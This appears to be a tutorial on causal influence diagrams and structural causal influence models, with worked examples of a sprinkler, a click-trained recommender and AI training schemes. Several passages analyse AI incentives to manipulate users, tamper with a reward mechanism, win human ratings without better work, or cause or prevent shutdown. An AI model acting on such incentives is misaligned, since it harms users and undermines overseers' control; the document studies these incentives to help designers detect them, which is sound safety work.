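# Causal influence diagrams: how to model an agent's decision and work out its incentives

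## Causal graphs, influence diagrams and how they were joined

A causal influence diagram is a drawing of cause and effect in which some nodes stand for an agent's decisions and others for the quantities that the agent maximises. An agent here is any system that chooses its actions to score well on some objective, such as a person, a firm or a trained program. Given an agent's objective and how its world works, researchers use the diagram to work out which facts would help the agent score higher if it knew them before acting, and what it would have an incentive to change.

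*Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Ortega and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a program that plays the video game Pong. The program has an incentive to send the ball where the opponent cannot reach it, and therefore an incentive to learn where those places are. Both incentives follow from the score and the way the game works, although neither is part of the score. They are obvious without a diagram, but in a larger system it is easy to miss an incentive or imagine one that isn't there. Causal influence diagrams offer a way to check. They combine the causal graph, from statistics and artificial intelligence, with the influence diagram, from decision analysis.

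### Graphs, probabilities and interventions

A directed acyclic graph is a set of nodes joined by arrows, in which following the arrows never leads back to the starting node. Each node stands for a variable. If an arrow runs from A to B, then A is a parent of B and B is a child of A. A directed path follows the arrows in the direction they point. If a directed path runs from A to another node, that node is a descendant of A, and A is its ancestor.

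Take a garden with a sprinkler on a timer, where the timer takes its setting from the weather forecast. Let Weather be whether a rain front is on its way. The front influences the forecast and also wets the grass, as does the sprinkler:

Weather → Forecast → Sprinkler → Grass

Weather → Grass

Weather and Sprinkler are the parents of Grass. Forecast has two descendants, Sprinkler and Grass.

A Bayesian network adds probabilities to such a graph. Every node gets a table that gives the chance of each of its values for each combination of its parents' values. Pearl (2014), in *Graphical Models for Probabilistic and Causal Reasoning*, shows that the probability of any complete state of affairs is then the product of the entries, one from each table. For the garden,

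P(w, f, s, g) = P(w) · P(f | w) · P(s | f) · P(g | w, s).

Describing the joint probabilities of four yes-or-no variables ordinarily takes 15 separate numbers. The garden example needs only nine because it has no arrow between Weather and Sprinkler or between Forecast and Grass. Each missing arrow represents an assumption that neither variable directly affects the other.

The next step uses invented figures. A front comes on 30% of days. The forecast is right 80% of the time, whether or not a front comes. The timer is unreliable, so the sprinkler runs on 90% of days with a dry forecast and on 10% of days with a rain forecast. The grass is wet if a front comes or the sprinkler runs, and dry otherwise.

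Someone who sees the sprinkler running should think rain less likely than before, because the sprinkler mostly runs after dry forecasts. The chance of a front falls from 30% to about 13%. But someone who switches the sprinkler on by hand learns nothing about the weather by doing so, and for them the chance stays at 30%. Pearl writes this second case as do(Sprinkler = on). To compute it, one deletes the arrow from Forecast to Sprinkler, removes the factor P(s | f) from the product and sets the sprinkler to "on" in the remaining factors. This works because each table describes a separate mechanism in the world. Switching the sprinkler on by hand replaces one mechanism and leaves the others as they were, so only the sprinkler's descendants can change.

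### When one variable carries information about another

Much of what follows about incentives depends on whether learning one variable would reveal anything about another when the values of some other variables are already known. D-separation is a test that answers this from the graph. The known variables d-separate the pair if every path between the two is blocked, counting paths whose arrows point in any direction. Whether a node blocks a path depends on the arrows on either side of it.

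In a chain, such as Weather → Forecast → Sprinkler, information passes between the two ends until someone observes the middle node. The sprinkler depends on the weather only through the forecast, so after a dry forecast the chance of a front is just under 10% whether or not the sprinkler ran.

A fork has a common cause in the middle, as in Forecast ← Weather → Grass, and it also closes when someone observes the middle variable. Observing the weather alone doesn't separate the forecast from the grass in this garden, because the forecast also affects the grass through the sprinkler. Separating them requires observing both the weather and whether the sprinkler ran. The sprinkler route is the stronger one, so the grass is wet on about 91% of days with a dry forecast but only 67% of days with a rain forecast.

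The collider, Weather → Grass ← Sprinkler, works the opposite way. Two arrows meet at the middle node, and the path is blocked until someone observes that node. If the forecast was dry and the grass is wet, the chance that a front came is about 11%. If a neighbour then says that the sprinkler never ran, the chance rises to 100%, since nothing else could have wetted the grass. Given the forecast, the two causes carried no information about each other until someone observed their common effect. Observing a descendant of the collider can also open the path. In Pearl's version of the example, which has a pavement instead of a lawn, learning that the pavement is slippery is enough.

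Everitt and colleagues explain in their background section that if the graph d-separates two variables, they are independent whatever numbers go in the tables. If it does not, at least one choice of numbers makes them dependent, though others may not. The arrows alone can therefore prove that a piece of information is useless, but they cannot prove that it is useful, only that it might be.

Data alone also cannot always settle which way an arrow points. Pearl and Thomas Verma proved in 1990 that two graphs fit exactly the same probability distributions if and only if they connect the same pairs of nodes and have the same colliders whose parents are not joined by an arrow. Reversing the arrow between Weather and Forecast in the garden graph, so that the forecast causes the weather, changes neither, so no record of the four variables, however long, could be used to tell the two graphs apart.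 They differ only in what they imply about interventions. On the reversed graph, printing a false forecast of rain would bring rain. Calling a graph causal means claiming that its arrows correctly show what interventions would affect.

The same distinction affects decisions. A utility is a number that scores an outcome, with higher numbers for better outcomes. The expected utility of an action is the average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each weighted by the outcome's probability if the agent takes that action.

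Suppose the gardener must now set the sprinkler by hand without seeing a forecast, and values wet grass at 10 and the water used at 5. Switching the sprinkler on gives a utility of 10 − 5 = 5. In the garden's records, the grass was wet on 55% of the days when the sprinkler was off, which suggests that leaving it off has an expected utility of 5.5. But on most of those days the sprinkler was off because rain was forecast. If the gardener keeps it off regardless, the grass is wet only when a front comes, on 30% of days, and the expected utility is 3. A gardener who relied on the correlation would therefore leave the sprinkler off and expect 5.5, but would get 3 on average instead of the 5 from switching it on.

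### From decision analysis to predicting an optimiser

Decision analysts, who advise clients on choices under uncertainty, were drawing graphs of such problems before the causal reading was available. One of their basic quantities, the value of information, goes back to a 1966 paper by Ronald Howard. It measures how much better a person can expect to do by learning some fact before choosing. Clients can use it to judge what a survey or a test drilling is worth. To calculate it, analysts used decision trees, which have a separate branch for every combination of choices and events. These trees grow quickly, and one with ten yes-or-no variables has 1,024 end points.

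Analysts developed the influence diagram to avoid this problem. According to *Comment on Influence Diagram Retrospective*, they first used one in 1973, to model political conflicts in the Persian Gulf and measure the value of information that the US Defense Intelligence Agency collected there, because the region had too many scenarios for a conventional tree. Howard and James Matheson, who usually get credit for the invention, date it to the mid-1970s in their *Influence Diagram Retrospective*, and Horvitz (2005), in *From the Guest Editor*, dates it to the late 1970s. The dates probably differ because some sources count from the first use and others from the first general description. The best-known description, a 1981 technical report, was not published in a journal until 2005. Horvitz recalls that readers had to track down the report themselves until then.

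An influence diagram takes a graph of uncertain variables and adds nodes for decisions and for utility. Arrows into a decision show what the decision maker knows at that point. *Influence Diagrams* (Howard and Matheson, 2005) presents it as a description formal enough for a computer and easy for people without technical training to understand. The Persian Gulf analysts, who had wanted smaller trees, found that the diagrams also helped them talk to experts and policy makers. In 1986 Ross Shachter published a procedure for solving a diagram directly, by reversing arrows and removing nodes one at a time, without first turning it back into a tree.

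Accounts differ on how much this work influenced artificial intelligence. Pearl (2005), in *Influence Diagrams—Historical and Personal Perspectives*, argues that its effect on automated reasoning was mild because the original diagrams lacked a formal basis for, among other things, reading off independencies and computing efficiently. Bayesian networks had that basis from the start, and researchers built on them. Pearl is not a neutral source, since he was the main developer of Bayesian networks. Horvitz (2005) says that influence diagrams were well known in artificial intelligence and mentions their use in research on causation.

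Some of that research was by David Heckerman and Shachter. Decision analysts had avoided the word "cause", they thought, largely because nobody had given them a precise definition. In 1994 Heckerman and Shachter, in *A Decision-Based View of Causality*, offered one, and with it the name "causal influence diagram". They begin from the variables that would come out the same whatever the decision maker chose. The causes of a variable are then, roughly, a smallest set of other variables such that, if those stay the same, the variable stays the same too, whatever the decision. (A variable that no decision can affect has no causes in this sense.)

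Their example of why ordinary influence diagrams fall short is a bet on a fair coin, drawn with only two variables, the bet and the win. The chance of winning is one half whichever side the person backs, so an ordinary diagram, whose arrows record only probabilistic dependence, needs no arrow from bet to win. Yet on any particular toss, a different bet would have changed whether the person won. In a causal influence diagram, as they define it, a different decision can change a variable only if at least one of the variable's parents changes too, so the diagram needs an arrow from bet to win.

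This makes the diagram only partly causal. Variables that no decision can affect satisfy the condition automatically, so the arrows among them may show only correlation. In the garden, if the only decision is whether to run the sprinkler, a backwards arrow from Forecast to Weather satisfies the condition. The gardener can still work out how likely rain is after a given forecast, whichever way the arrow points. In *Decision-Theoretic Foundations for Causal Reasoning* (1995), Heckerman and Shachter accepted that the ordinary diagram is good enough for making decisions. They wanted a causal one to answer counterfactual questions about what would have happened had someone chosen differently.

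The 1995 paper also objects to Pearl's choice of basic concept, an intervention that sets one variable and affects others only through it. Heckerman and Shachter imagine giving someone a large sum of money and telling them it is stolen. If the person doesn't care where money comes from, the gift affects their happiness only through their wealth, but for most people it would also affect happiness directly. So one must already know what causes happiness before one can say whether the gift is an intervention on wealth, which makes the definition circular. Their own version avoids this circularity but makes causal claims depend on which decisions are available. A person's genes count as a cause of lung cancer only relative to some decision that could alter them, perhaps an imaginary one about gene therapy.

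In 2002, the statistician Philip Dawid proposed another way to join the two traditions. He added interventions to the graph as extra nodes, each showing whether someone is setting a variable or leaving it to its usual causes. The ordinary rules of conditional independence then apply to both observation and intervention. Dawid (2014) considers this philosophically and mathematically simpler than approaches that add potential responses or deterministic functions, and Dawid (2024), in *What Is a Causal Graph?*, still calls it the cleanest representation available.

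Everitt, Ortega, Barnes and Legg, working at DeepMind in 2019, followed Pearl. They kept the older name but required every arrow to be causal, including those upstream of all decisions. The garden example shows why they needed the stricter rule. Suppose someone wants to know whether the sprinkler's controller would gain from tampering with the forecast. If the diagram has an arrow from Forecast to Weather, the answer is yes, because a false forecast of rain would bring free water. That diagram was good enough for choosing when to water, but it wrongly implies that the controller has a reason to tamper with the forecast.

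The larger change was in who draws the diagram and why. An influence diagram gives probabilities for every node except the decisions. Decision analysts left the decision probabilities unspecified because their client had yet to choose, and they drew the diagram to recommend a choice. Everitt and colleagues instead analyse the decision-maker as outside observers. They assume that the system making the decision will maximise expected utility, and work out what follows. They compare this with the philosopher Daniel Dennett's distinction between predicting a thing from its physical workings, for which a plain causal graph is suited, and predicting it from its goals, for which an influence diagram is better.

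Howard's value of information was the most a client should pay to learn a fact. An outsider can instead use it as a warning that a system may exploit the fact if it can get it. For instance, a program that sorts job applications may use the candidates' ethnicity. Everitt and colleagues also ask what a system could gain by influencing, and give the example of a learning system that might take control of the mechanism that delivers its reward.

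A diagram has to meet stricter conditions when it is used to predict a machine's behaviour than when it is used to advise a person. Heckerman and Shachter treated a diagram as a record of one person's beliefs, so two people could disagree about whether smoking causes cancer, draw different diagrams and both be "correct", provided each acted consistently. For a prediction about someone else's machine to be reliable, the arrows have to match the environment in which the system operates, the utility has to match what the system actually optimises, and the system has to optimise well enough for the best policy to be a fair guide to what it does. If these conditions hold, a designer can compare systems before building them, because, as Everitt and colleagues point out, different algorithms and training methods can give different diagrams, some with troubling incentives and some without.

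## Drawing the diagram with decision, utility and chance nodes and information links

A causal influence diagram, or CID, sorts the variables of a causal graph into three kinds. A decision node is a variable whose value the agent chooses. A utility node is a number that the agent tries to maximise, and if a diagram has several, the agent maximises their expected sum. The other variables are chance nodes, which are set by the environment and which the agent may or may not be able to observe.

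*Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey et al., 2021) defines a CID as a directed acyclic graph whose nodes V are divided into chance nodes X (which the paper calls "structure nodes"), decision nodes D and utility nodes U. Utility nodes cannot have children. Most papers draw decisions as squares or rectangles, utilities as diamonds, and chance nodes as circles or rounded boxes.

The meaning of an arrow depends on the type of node it points to. An arrow into a chance or utility node represents direct causal influence, which means that changing the first variable can change the second even if every other variable in the diagram stays fixed. An arrow into a decision node is an information link, which means that the agent knows the first variable's value when it chooses, though it may ignore that value. Once someone specifies a policy, a rule that gives a decision for each possible set of observations,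 the decision responds to its parents as any other variable does. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) uses the same node types and the same meaning for arrows into decisions.

The smallest useful example is a one-step decision process. A heating controller reads the room temperature S1, sets the heater A1, and an hour later gets a comfort score R2 that depends on the new temperature S2:

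S1 ⇢ A1 → S2 → R2

S1 → S2

The dotted arrow is the information link. A1 is the decision node, R2 is the utility node, and the two temperatures are chance nodes. No arrow runs from A1 to R2, so the controller's score depends on the heater only through the temperature. If the score also included the cost of electricity, the diagram would need that arrow.

### The agent and the moment of choice

A larger example, adapted from *Agent Incentives*, is a program that picks posts for social media users and is trained with a reward for clicks. In the paper, the designers want posts that suit each user's interests but don't want polarising posts that manipulate users into clicking more predictably.

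The first step in drawing the diagram is to name the agent, which here is the trained program. The company that runs the service and its users also make decisions, but each would need a diagram with different decisions and a different utility. Whether the program behaves enough like an optimiser to count as an agent is an empirical question, but treating something as an agent is also partly a matter of convenience. In *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams*, Everitt, Kumar and colleagues (2019) considered training schemes in which earlier AI systems help to train later ones. They could have given the helpers their own decisions and utilities, but found that this complicated the diagram without adding much insight, so they treated the helpers as part of the process that produces the training data.

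The next step is to choose which moment of choice the decision node represents. For the recommender, it could be when the program picks one post for one user, or when it settles on a whole policy before any user arrives. In the second case, the post is a chance node that depends on the policy and on what the program has observed about the user.

Whether the decision node represents an act or a policy matters if anything responds to the policy itself. In Newcomb's problem, a predictor has already guessed whether a person will take one box or two, and has put a large sum in the first box only if it guessed that they would take only that box. *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory* (2026) has one node for the act and another for the person's decision theory, the general way in which they make choices. No arrow runs from the act to the prediction, because the prediction came first.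 But if the predictor can measure things that the decision theory affects, such as eye movements or neural activity, then the decision theory affects the prediction, and through it the money, by a route that doesn't pass through the act. The agent controls that route if the decision is which rule to follow, but not if the only decision node is the act.

If a human supervisor sometimes overrides the program, that is another reason to choose the policy as the decision, because the program no longer fully controls which action takes place. *Agent Incentives* covers only diagrams with one decision. Everitt and colleagues consider this enough for supervised learning (training on labelled examples), one-off choices between options, and choosing a whole policy in a longer process. Modelling a single post is enough for the recommender, because nothing in the example reacts to the program's rule.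 A series of posts would need a decision node for each.

### Choosing variables and giving them types

The recommender's diagram has five variables:

- I, the user's initial opinion, is a chance node.
- M, the program's estimate of that opinion, is a chance node.
- D, the post, is the decision node.
- O, the user's later opinion, after seeing the post, is a chance node.
- U, the number of clicks, is the utility node.

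Leaving out variables such as the user's age or the time of day is usually harmless, but the diagram must include any common cause of two variables already in it. In their 2019 comparison of safety frameworks, Everitt and colleagues included a scheme that trains a model of the reward from human feedback. They left that model out of the diagram and drew arrows straight from the feedback to the reward. They had to include the human's preferences, though, because these explain why separate pieces of feedback resemble each other even though neither causes the other.

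The initial opinion plays the same part in the recommender. It belongs in the diagram even though the program never observes it. Without it, the only connection between the estimate and the later opinion would run through the post. The estimate would then carry no information about how the user will respond to any given post, and the diagram would imply that the program has no use for the estimate.

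How finely to split a variable depends on what the diagram is for. The same comparison sometimes uses one node for the whole state of the environment and sometimes gives the part that determines the reward its own node. Extra nodes let readers ask more questions but make the overall pattern harder to see. A reasonable rule is to split a node if the agent might influence one part of it without the other, or if someone will later want to ask about only one part.

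A CID also assumes that the agent knows the probabilities that govern its environment, but it can still represent uncertainty about how the environment works. In their first paper on incentives, Everitt and colleagues add an unobserved chance node, Θ, for whatever the agent doesn't know. If the program doesn't know how easily users change their minds, Θ stands for this, with an arrow to O and no arrow to D. The program starts with probabilities for the possible values of Θ, and in a longer process it could revise them as it observes what users do.

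The utility node needs the most care. If the diagram is meant to predict what the program will do, the utility should be the quantity that training rewards, which here is clicks, and not what the designers hope to achieve. This holds even if the program no longer receives a reward once it is in use, for example because a company froze its parameters before release. Everitt and colleagues, in the comparison, call the utility in that case "a kind of fiction", but it still predicts the program's behaviour, because the program acts as if it were maximising the reward it had in training.

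Sometimes the agent observes its reward and uses it in later decisions. If utility nodes can't have outgoing arrows, drawing this takes two nodes. A chance node represents the clicks and has an arrow to a utility node, which copies its value, and an information link to the next decision. In their early papers, Everitt and colleagues let utility nodes have outgoing arrows, because they thought the ban was unnecessary and made processes with repeated rewards awkward to draw. The two conventions can describe the same situations, but a reader has to know which one a paper uses.

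### Causal arrows, and the ones left out

*An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists three sources for the arrows in a causal diagram: a template for a familiar type of problem, prior knowledge, and an algorithm that learns structure from data. Most CIDs of AI systems rely on the first two. The 2019 comparison gives two conditions that the diagram should meet, whichever source is used. There should be a directed path from X to Y if and only if an outside intervention that changed X could affect Y. And if two variables still carry information about each other once certain others are known, the diagram should not d-separate them given those others.

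For the recommender this gives:

I → M ⇢ D → O → U

I → O

D → U

The service bases its estimate on the user's past behavior, which reflects their opinion, so we draw I → M. People mostly keep their opinions (I → O), but a post may change them (D → O). Some posts attract clicks from almost anyone (D → U), and people also click on what fits their views at the time (O → U). The arrows don't show how strong these effects are, so specifying that requires numbers.

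Because the diagram is causal, the arrows upstream of the decision also represent possible effects of interventions. I → M means that changing the user's opinion before the service makes its estimate could change the estimate.

The recommender's five nodes form ten pairs, of which six have arrows and four don't. The missing arrows are the strongest assumptions in the diagram, because each rules out a direct effect of any size, while an arrow such as D → O allows for posts that transform people's opinions as well as posts that barely affect them. The missing arrow from M to U, for instance, means that the estimate affects clicks only through the post. That would be false if the service printed "because you follow politics" above each post, since users would then see part of the estimate. Likewise, the missing arrow from I to U means that the initial opinion affects clicks only through the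 estimate and the later opinion.

When it is unclear whether a variable directly affects a chance or utility node, it is safer to draw the arrow. An unnecessary arrow doesn't rule out any incentive that was possible without it, because the new parent may have no effect. At worst, the diagram suggests an incentive that the system doesn't have. Omitting an arrow that belongs there can make the diagram appear to prove that a system has no incentive to do something when it does.

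Sometimes a designer leaves out an arrow to express a requirement. *AGI Agent Safety by Iteratively Improving the Utility Function* (2020) uses separate nodes for an input terminal and the rest of the world, and omits every arrow from the terminal to the rest of the world at the next step to reflect a constraint on the design. Conclusions from such a diagram apply to a real machine only if the machine meets the constraint.

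To predict what a program will do, the drafter should draw arrows that describe the environment it trains in. In ordinary supervised learning, the correct labels are fixed independently of the program's answers, so no arrow runs from answer to label. People may act on the answers after release and so change the outcomes, but Everitt and colleagues argue in the comparison that the program keeps acting as if its answers had no such effect, so the drafter should still leave the arrow out. A stock price predictor that trains on prices recorded after traders have read its predictions does need an arrow from answer to outcome. If it predicts that a company's shares will be worthless in a week and investors trust it, the company may go bankrupt, and the predictor gets full reward for being right.

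### Information links and the check for cycles

The recommender has one information link, from M to D. I has no link to D because the program has only an estimate of the user's opinion. Information links show what the agent has access to when it chooses, so a fact stored in the company's databases gets a link only if it reaches the program by then.

Unlike a causal arrow, an information link isn't safe to add when in doubt. Suppose someone draws a link from I to D because the program might be able to see the user's opinion. With that link, the estimate would add no information about how the user will respond, and the diagram would imply that the program doesn't need it. In fact the estimate is all the program has. An unnecessary link can therefore hide an incentive as well as create a false one, so it is best to draw the diagram both ways if the program's access is uncertain.

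The last step is to check that no path leads back to its starting point. One way is to repeatedly cross out a node with no incoming arrows, along with its outgoing arrows. If some nodes remain and all of them have incoming arrows, the graph contains a cycle. The recommender's nodes can all be crossed out, in the order I, M, D, O, U, so its graph has no cycle.

Drawing the diagram is easy to automate. In *Enhancing LLM Agent Safety via Causal Influence Prompting*, Hahm, Jin and colleagues (2025) had language models draw CIDs of their own tasks by calling functions that add nodes and arrows. Another function checked the result for cycles and disconnected parts, though an automatic check like this can't detect that an arrow is missing or runs the wrong way. The model then received its diagram as text, with instructions to reason about consequences before acting. With GPT-4o, a model from 2024,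 this raised the refusal rate on a benchmark of risky code from 31% under an ordinary safety prompt to 47%. The result suggests that the exercise makes models more cautious, but it is weak evidence that their diagrams were accurate.

### Comparing two training schemes

The 2019 comparison put proposals for safe AI into one notation to make their assumptions easier to see. Two of the proposals, reward modelling and cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), aim to make an agent learn what a person wants, and they can sound much alike when described in words.

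In reward modelling, a person gives feedback on what the agent has done, such as a rating or a preference between two attempts. The feedback trains a model, and the agent's reward is the model's output. With one round of feedback, the main arrows are:

Preferences → Feedback → Reward

Action → State → Reward

Action → Feedback

State → Feedback

In CIRL, the person and the agent act in the same environment and try to maximise the same reward. Only the person knows what earns the reward, and the agent has to infer it from what the person does. In one round in which the person acts first, the arrows are:

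Preferences ⇢ Person's action ⇢ Agent's action → State → Reward

Person's action → State

Preferences → Reward

In CIRL, preferences affect the reward directly, whereas in reward modelling they affect it through the person's feedback. Everitt and colleagues consider this the key difference. The agent's behaviour also affects the feedback, so a reward-modelling agent has a path from its actions to its reward through the person's judgement. If it can get better ratings without doing better work, its reward goes up. A CIRL agent can influence the person too, but this doesn't change which states earn a reward. The drawback is that a CIRL agent never sees the reward, and may still be unsure how much it has earned when the task is over.

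The direct arrow in CIRL is harder to implement than to draw, because designers have to make a program that maximises its best estimate of a quantity it does not observe, rather than a signal it receives. If the program instead maximises the output of a model trained on human behaviour, the reward-modelling diagram is the correct one, even if the designers call the system CIRL.

Two different agent designs can have the same diagram. *AGI Agent Safety by Iteratively Improving the Utility Function* (2020) proposes a safety layer for an agent, but its best diagram of that agent fits the version without the layer equally well. The two agents have the same variables and arrows, so they must differ in the functions that relate the variables. A follow-up, *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021), reports similar trouble with indifference methods, which adjust an agent's objective so that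 it gains nothing by causing or preventing some event, such as its own shutdown. Drawing graphs that showed how these methods worked was much harder than expected.

### Building utility nodes from a causal graph

Utility nodes are harder to draw for a decision like a doctor's, where many outcomes matter and some matter because of others, than for a trained program, whose objective someone has already written down. *A Causal Markov Condition for Value* (Vassend, 2026) offers an algorithm for drawing them in these harder cases.

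It depends on a notion of conditional value. The value of x given y is what x adds once y is in place:

u(x | y) = u(x, y) − u(y)

Vassend proposes that once the direct effects of a variable are given, its added value should not depend on anything else except perhaps its own causes. In a Bayesian network, a variable's parents make its non-descendants irrelevant to its probability. Here the children make the non-ancestors irrelevant to its value. If this condition holds throughout the graph, the total value is a sum with one term for each variable:

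u(X1, …, Xn) = u(X1 | children of X1) + … + u(Xn | children of Xn)

The algorithm takes a causal graph and a list of the variables whose term isn't zero. For each listed variable, it creates one utility node and draws arrows to that node from the variable and its children.

Vassend's example is a decision about whether to give a patient an antibiotic. The drug affects symptom relief and the chance of an adverse reaction. Both of these affect the length of the hospital stay and the patient's welfare, and the length of stay affects welfare too. If all four outcomes have value of their own, the algorithm gives four utility nodes with these parents:

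- relief, stay and welfare
- reaction, stay and welfare
- stay and welfare
- welfare

The antibiotic gets no utility node because it matters only through its effects. The method can also greatly reduce the number of value judgements needed. Ten yes-or-no variables have 1,024 combinations to value, but if each has at most two children, Vassend's bound limits the separate judgements to 80.

The main condition is that the graph includes every shared effect of any two of its variables. Suppose the patient has a risk factor that makes an adverse reaction to the antibiotic more likely. If the graph omits the adverse reaction, it contains no shared effect of the antibiotic and the risk factor, so the method wrongly treats the risk factor as irrelevant to the value of giving the drug. Vassend regards the condition as a working assumption that people revise as they learn more, and argues that all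 decision-making relies on something like it.

The condition concerns how a reasonable person's values should fit together, and can't be used to discover what a machine optimises. Suppose a recommender's clicks are a chance node and the only variable valued for its own sake. The algorithm then returns one utility node with one arrow, from clicks, which the designers already knew. The condition is more useful earlier, when people are deciding what they want a system to achieve.

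### Three ways to get the diagram wrong

Using the designers' goal as the utility is probably the easiest mistake to make. The recommender's designers want posts that suit the interests a user already has, so a drafter might make U the match between the post and the initial opinion:

I → M ⇢ D → U

I → U

I → O

D → O

Now no arrow leaves the later opinion, and the program seems to have nothing to gain by changing it. That would be true of the program the designers wanted, but their training rewards clicks. A diagram is suspect if no arrow leaves any of the decision's side effects. The remedy is to use the number that the training code maximises as the utility. Hahm and colleagues' diagram for a coding agent has utility nodes for helpfulness and safety. These make sense as instructions to the agent, but they aren't evidence of what the underlying language model's training rewarded.

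Another mistake is to add an information link from O to D to show that the program learns from its users' reactions. This creates the cycle D → O ⇢ D, which is not allowed, because the program would have to know the effect of a post before choosing it. The program actually learns from reactions to earlier posts. If those reactions came before the present decision, the estimate M already summarises them. To show how this post affects the next one, the diagram needs a second decision node, with an information link going into it from the reaction to this post.

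A drafter in a hurry may get rid of the cycle in a worse way. It is tempting to treat "the user's opinion" as one variable and merge I with O. The post affects the merged node, which affects the estimate, which leads back to the post. Deleting the arrow from the post to the opinion removes the cycle and leaves a tidy diagram:

Opinion → M ⇢ D → U

Opinion → U

This passes the automatic check but leaves out the program's influence on what people think. The test from the 2019 comparison reveals the error. Forcing the program to show a different post could change the user's opinion, so the diagram needs a directed path from D to that opinion. Merging the later opinion with the clicks is less harmful, because the arrow D → U then covers both the direct effect and the effect through changed opinions. That diagram is accurate, but nobody can use it to determine whether the program gains by changing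 people's minds.

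## Adding functions and probabilities to the diagram

The arrows in the recommender's diagram don't show how strong the effects are, so they aren't enough to work out which posts the program will choose. A structural causal influence model, or SCIM (pronounced "skim"), adds a function for every node except the decision, and probabilities for everything the diagram leaves out. Dawid proposed such a model in 2002 and called it a "functional influence diagram". Everitt and colleagues renamed it to match the structural causal model, Pearl's version for systems without an agent.

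### What the model contains

In a structural causal model, each node is a deterministic function of its parents and one exogenous variable, which represents all the influences on that node not shown in the diagram. All randomness in the model comes from these exogenous variables.

Everitt and colleagues define a SCIM as a combination of four things, ⟨G, E, F, P⟩:

- G is a causal influence diagram. Each node has a finite number of possible values, and the values of utility nodes are real numbers.
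- E is a set of exogenous variables, one for each node, including the decision.
- F is a set of structural functions, one for each node except decisions. Each function takes the node's parents and its exogenous variable and returns the node's value.
- P gives the probabilities of the exogenous variables, which must be independent of one another.

The independence requirement is the formal reason why a diagram must include any common cause of two of its variables.

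Carey (2024), in *Incentives and AI Safety in Causal Models*, builds the same kind of model in the opposite order. He starts with the functions and a list of what each decision observes, then derives the diagram from them. A chance or utility node gets an arrow only from variables that its function depends on, whereas in the 2021 definition a function need not depend on all of the node's parents.

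### The recommender's numbers

The figures for the recommender are invented for illustration. A post is either neutral or inflammatory, and a user is either calm or polarised. Before seeing the post, 30% of users are polarised. The program's estimate is right 80% of the time. A polarised user stays polarised whatever the program shows. A calm user becomes polarised with probability 0.6 after an inflammatory post and never after a neutral one.

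The chance of a click depends on the post and on the user's opinion after seeing it:

| | Calm | Polarised |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral post | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Inflammatory post | 0.1 | 0.9 |

To turn these probabilities into a SCIM, we move the randomness into exogenous variables, written here as ε with the name of the node:

| Node | Exogenous variable | Function |
|---|---|---|
| I, initial opinion | ε_I is "polarised" (0.3) or "calm" (0.7) | I = ε_I |
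| M, estimate | ε_M is "right" (0.8) or "wrong" (0.2) | M = I if ε_M is "right", and the opposite opinion otherwise |
| D, post | ε_D is a random number that a policy may use | none yet |
| O, later opinion | ε_O is "persuadable" (0.6) or "resistant" (0.4) | polarised if I is polarised, or if D is inflammatory and ε_O is "persuadable"; otherwise calm |
| U, clicks | ε_U is a whole number from 1 to 10, all equally likely | 1 if ε_U is at most ten times the click chance; otherwise 0 |

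For example, a user with ε_U = 4 clicks on a neutral post if calm and on an inflammatory post if polarised, but not in the other two cases. Given all the exogenous values and the post, the functions determine everything else. The probability of any outcome is the total probability of the exogenous values that produce it.

### Policies and the best one

The decision node has no function because the model describes the agent's situation but doesn't specify its behaviour. A policy supplies this function, which *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour* (Carey, Langlois and colleagues, 2020) calls the "missing structural function". For the recommender, a policy π takes the estimate M and the random number ε_D and returns a post. A policy that never randomises ignores ε_D.

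Once the policy is specified, every node has a function, so the SCIM is an ordinary structural causal model. All of Pearl's methods for calculating the effects of interventions then apply.

An optimal policy is any policy with the highest expected total utility. More than one policy can be optimal, so definitions of incentives are usually based on what holds under all of them.

The program has four policies that don't randomise, because it can choose either post for either value of the estimate. If it always shows inflammatory posts, a user ends up polarised with probability 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.72. The expected number of clicks per post is

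0.72 × 0.9 + 0.28 × 0.1 = 0.676.

If it always shows neutral posts, nobody's opinion changes and the expected number is

0.3 × 0.2 + 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.41.

The two policies that use the estimate fall in between:

| Post if estimate is calm | Post if estimate is polarised | Expected clicks |
|---|---|---|
| Inflammatory | Inflammatory | 0.676 |
| Neutral | Inflammatory | 0.589 |
| Inflammatory | Neutral | 0.497 |
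| Neutral | Neutral | 0.410 |

Always showing inflammatory posts is therefore optimal. Randomising can't improve on it, since a random policy only averages the results of these four.

Both kinds of user are more likely to click on the inflammatory post. A user who starts out polarised clicks on it with probability 0.9, against 0.2 for a neutral post. For a user who starts out calm, the probabilities are 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.58 and 0.5. The program would therefore make the same choice if it observed the user's opinion exactly. This matters for working out which observations are material.

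Showing inflammatory posts to calm users is worthwhile only if it polarises enough of them, because those who stay calm click on such posts only 10% of the time. If the posts polarised fewer than about 41% of calm users, instead of 60%, the best policy would be to show neutral posts to users the program estimates to be calm. The diagram would be the same, so the arrows alone don't determine the optimal policy.

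### What would have happened

In a SCIM, an intervention do(X = x) replaces the function for X with the constant x. Everitt and colleagues also use soft interventions, which replace the function with a different function of the same inputs. For instance, a soft intervention on the estimate M could make the service guess "calm" whenever it now guesses "polarised".

If d is a particular post, O_d is the opinion the user would have after do(D = d). Pearl calls such a variable a potential response. O without a subscript is the opinion the user has under the program's actual policy.

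Suppose a user starts out calm and persuadable, with ε_U = 4. The optimal policy shows this user an inflammatory post, so O is polarised, and the user clicks. If d is the neutral post, O_d is calm. The user would have clicked on that post too, so U_d, the number of clicks after do(D = d), is also 1.

The post affected this user in two ways, as something to click on and as an influence on the user's opinion. To separate the two effects, Everitt and colleagues use a nested counterfactual, U_{O_d}. This is the number of clicks on the post that the program actually showed, if the user's opinion had been what it would have been after post d. For any exogenous values ε, the definition is

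U_{O_d}(ε) = U_o(ε), where o = O_d(ε).

To calculate U_{O_d}, we first work out the user's opinion under post d. We then return to the actual post, set the opinion to that value and work out the clicks. The example user would see the inflammatory post while still calm and wouldn't click, so U_{O_d} is 0.

Averaging over all users gives three different figures when d is the neutral post:

- The actual expected clicks, E[U], are 0.676.
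- The expected clicks if everyone saw the neutral post, E[U_d], are 0.41.
- The expected clicks if everyone saw the inflammatory post but had the opinions they would have after the neutral one, E[U_{O_d}], are 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.34.

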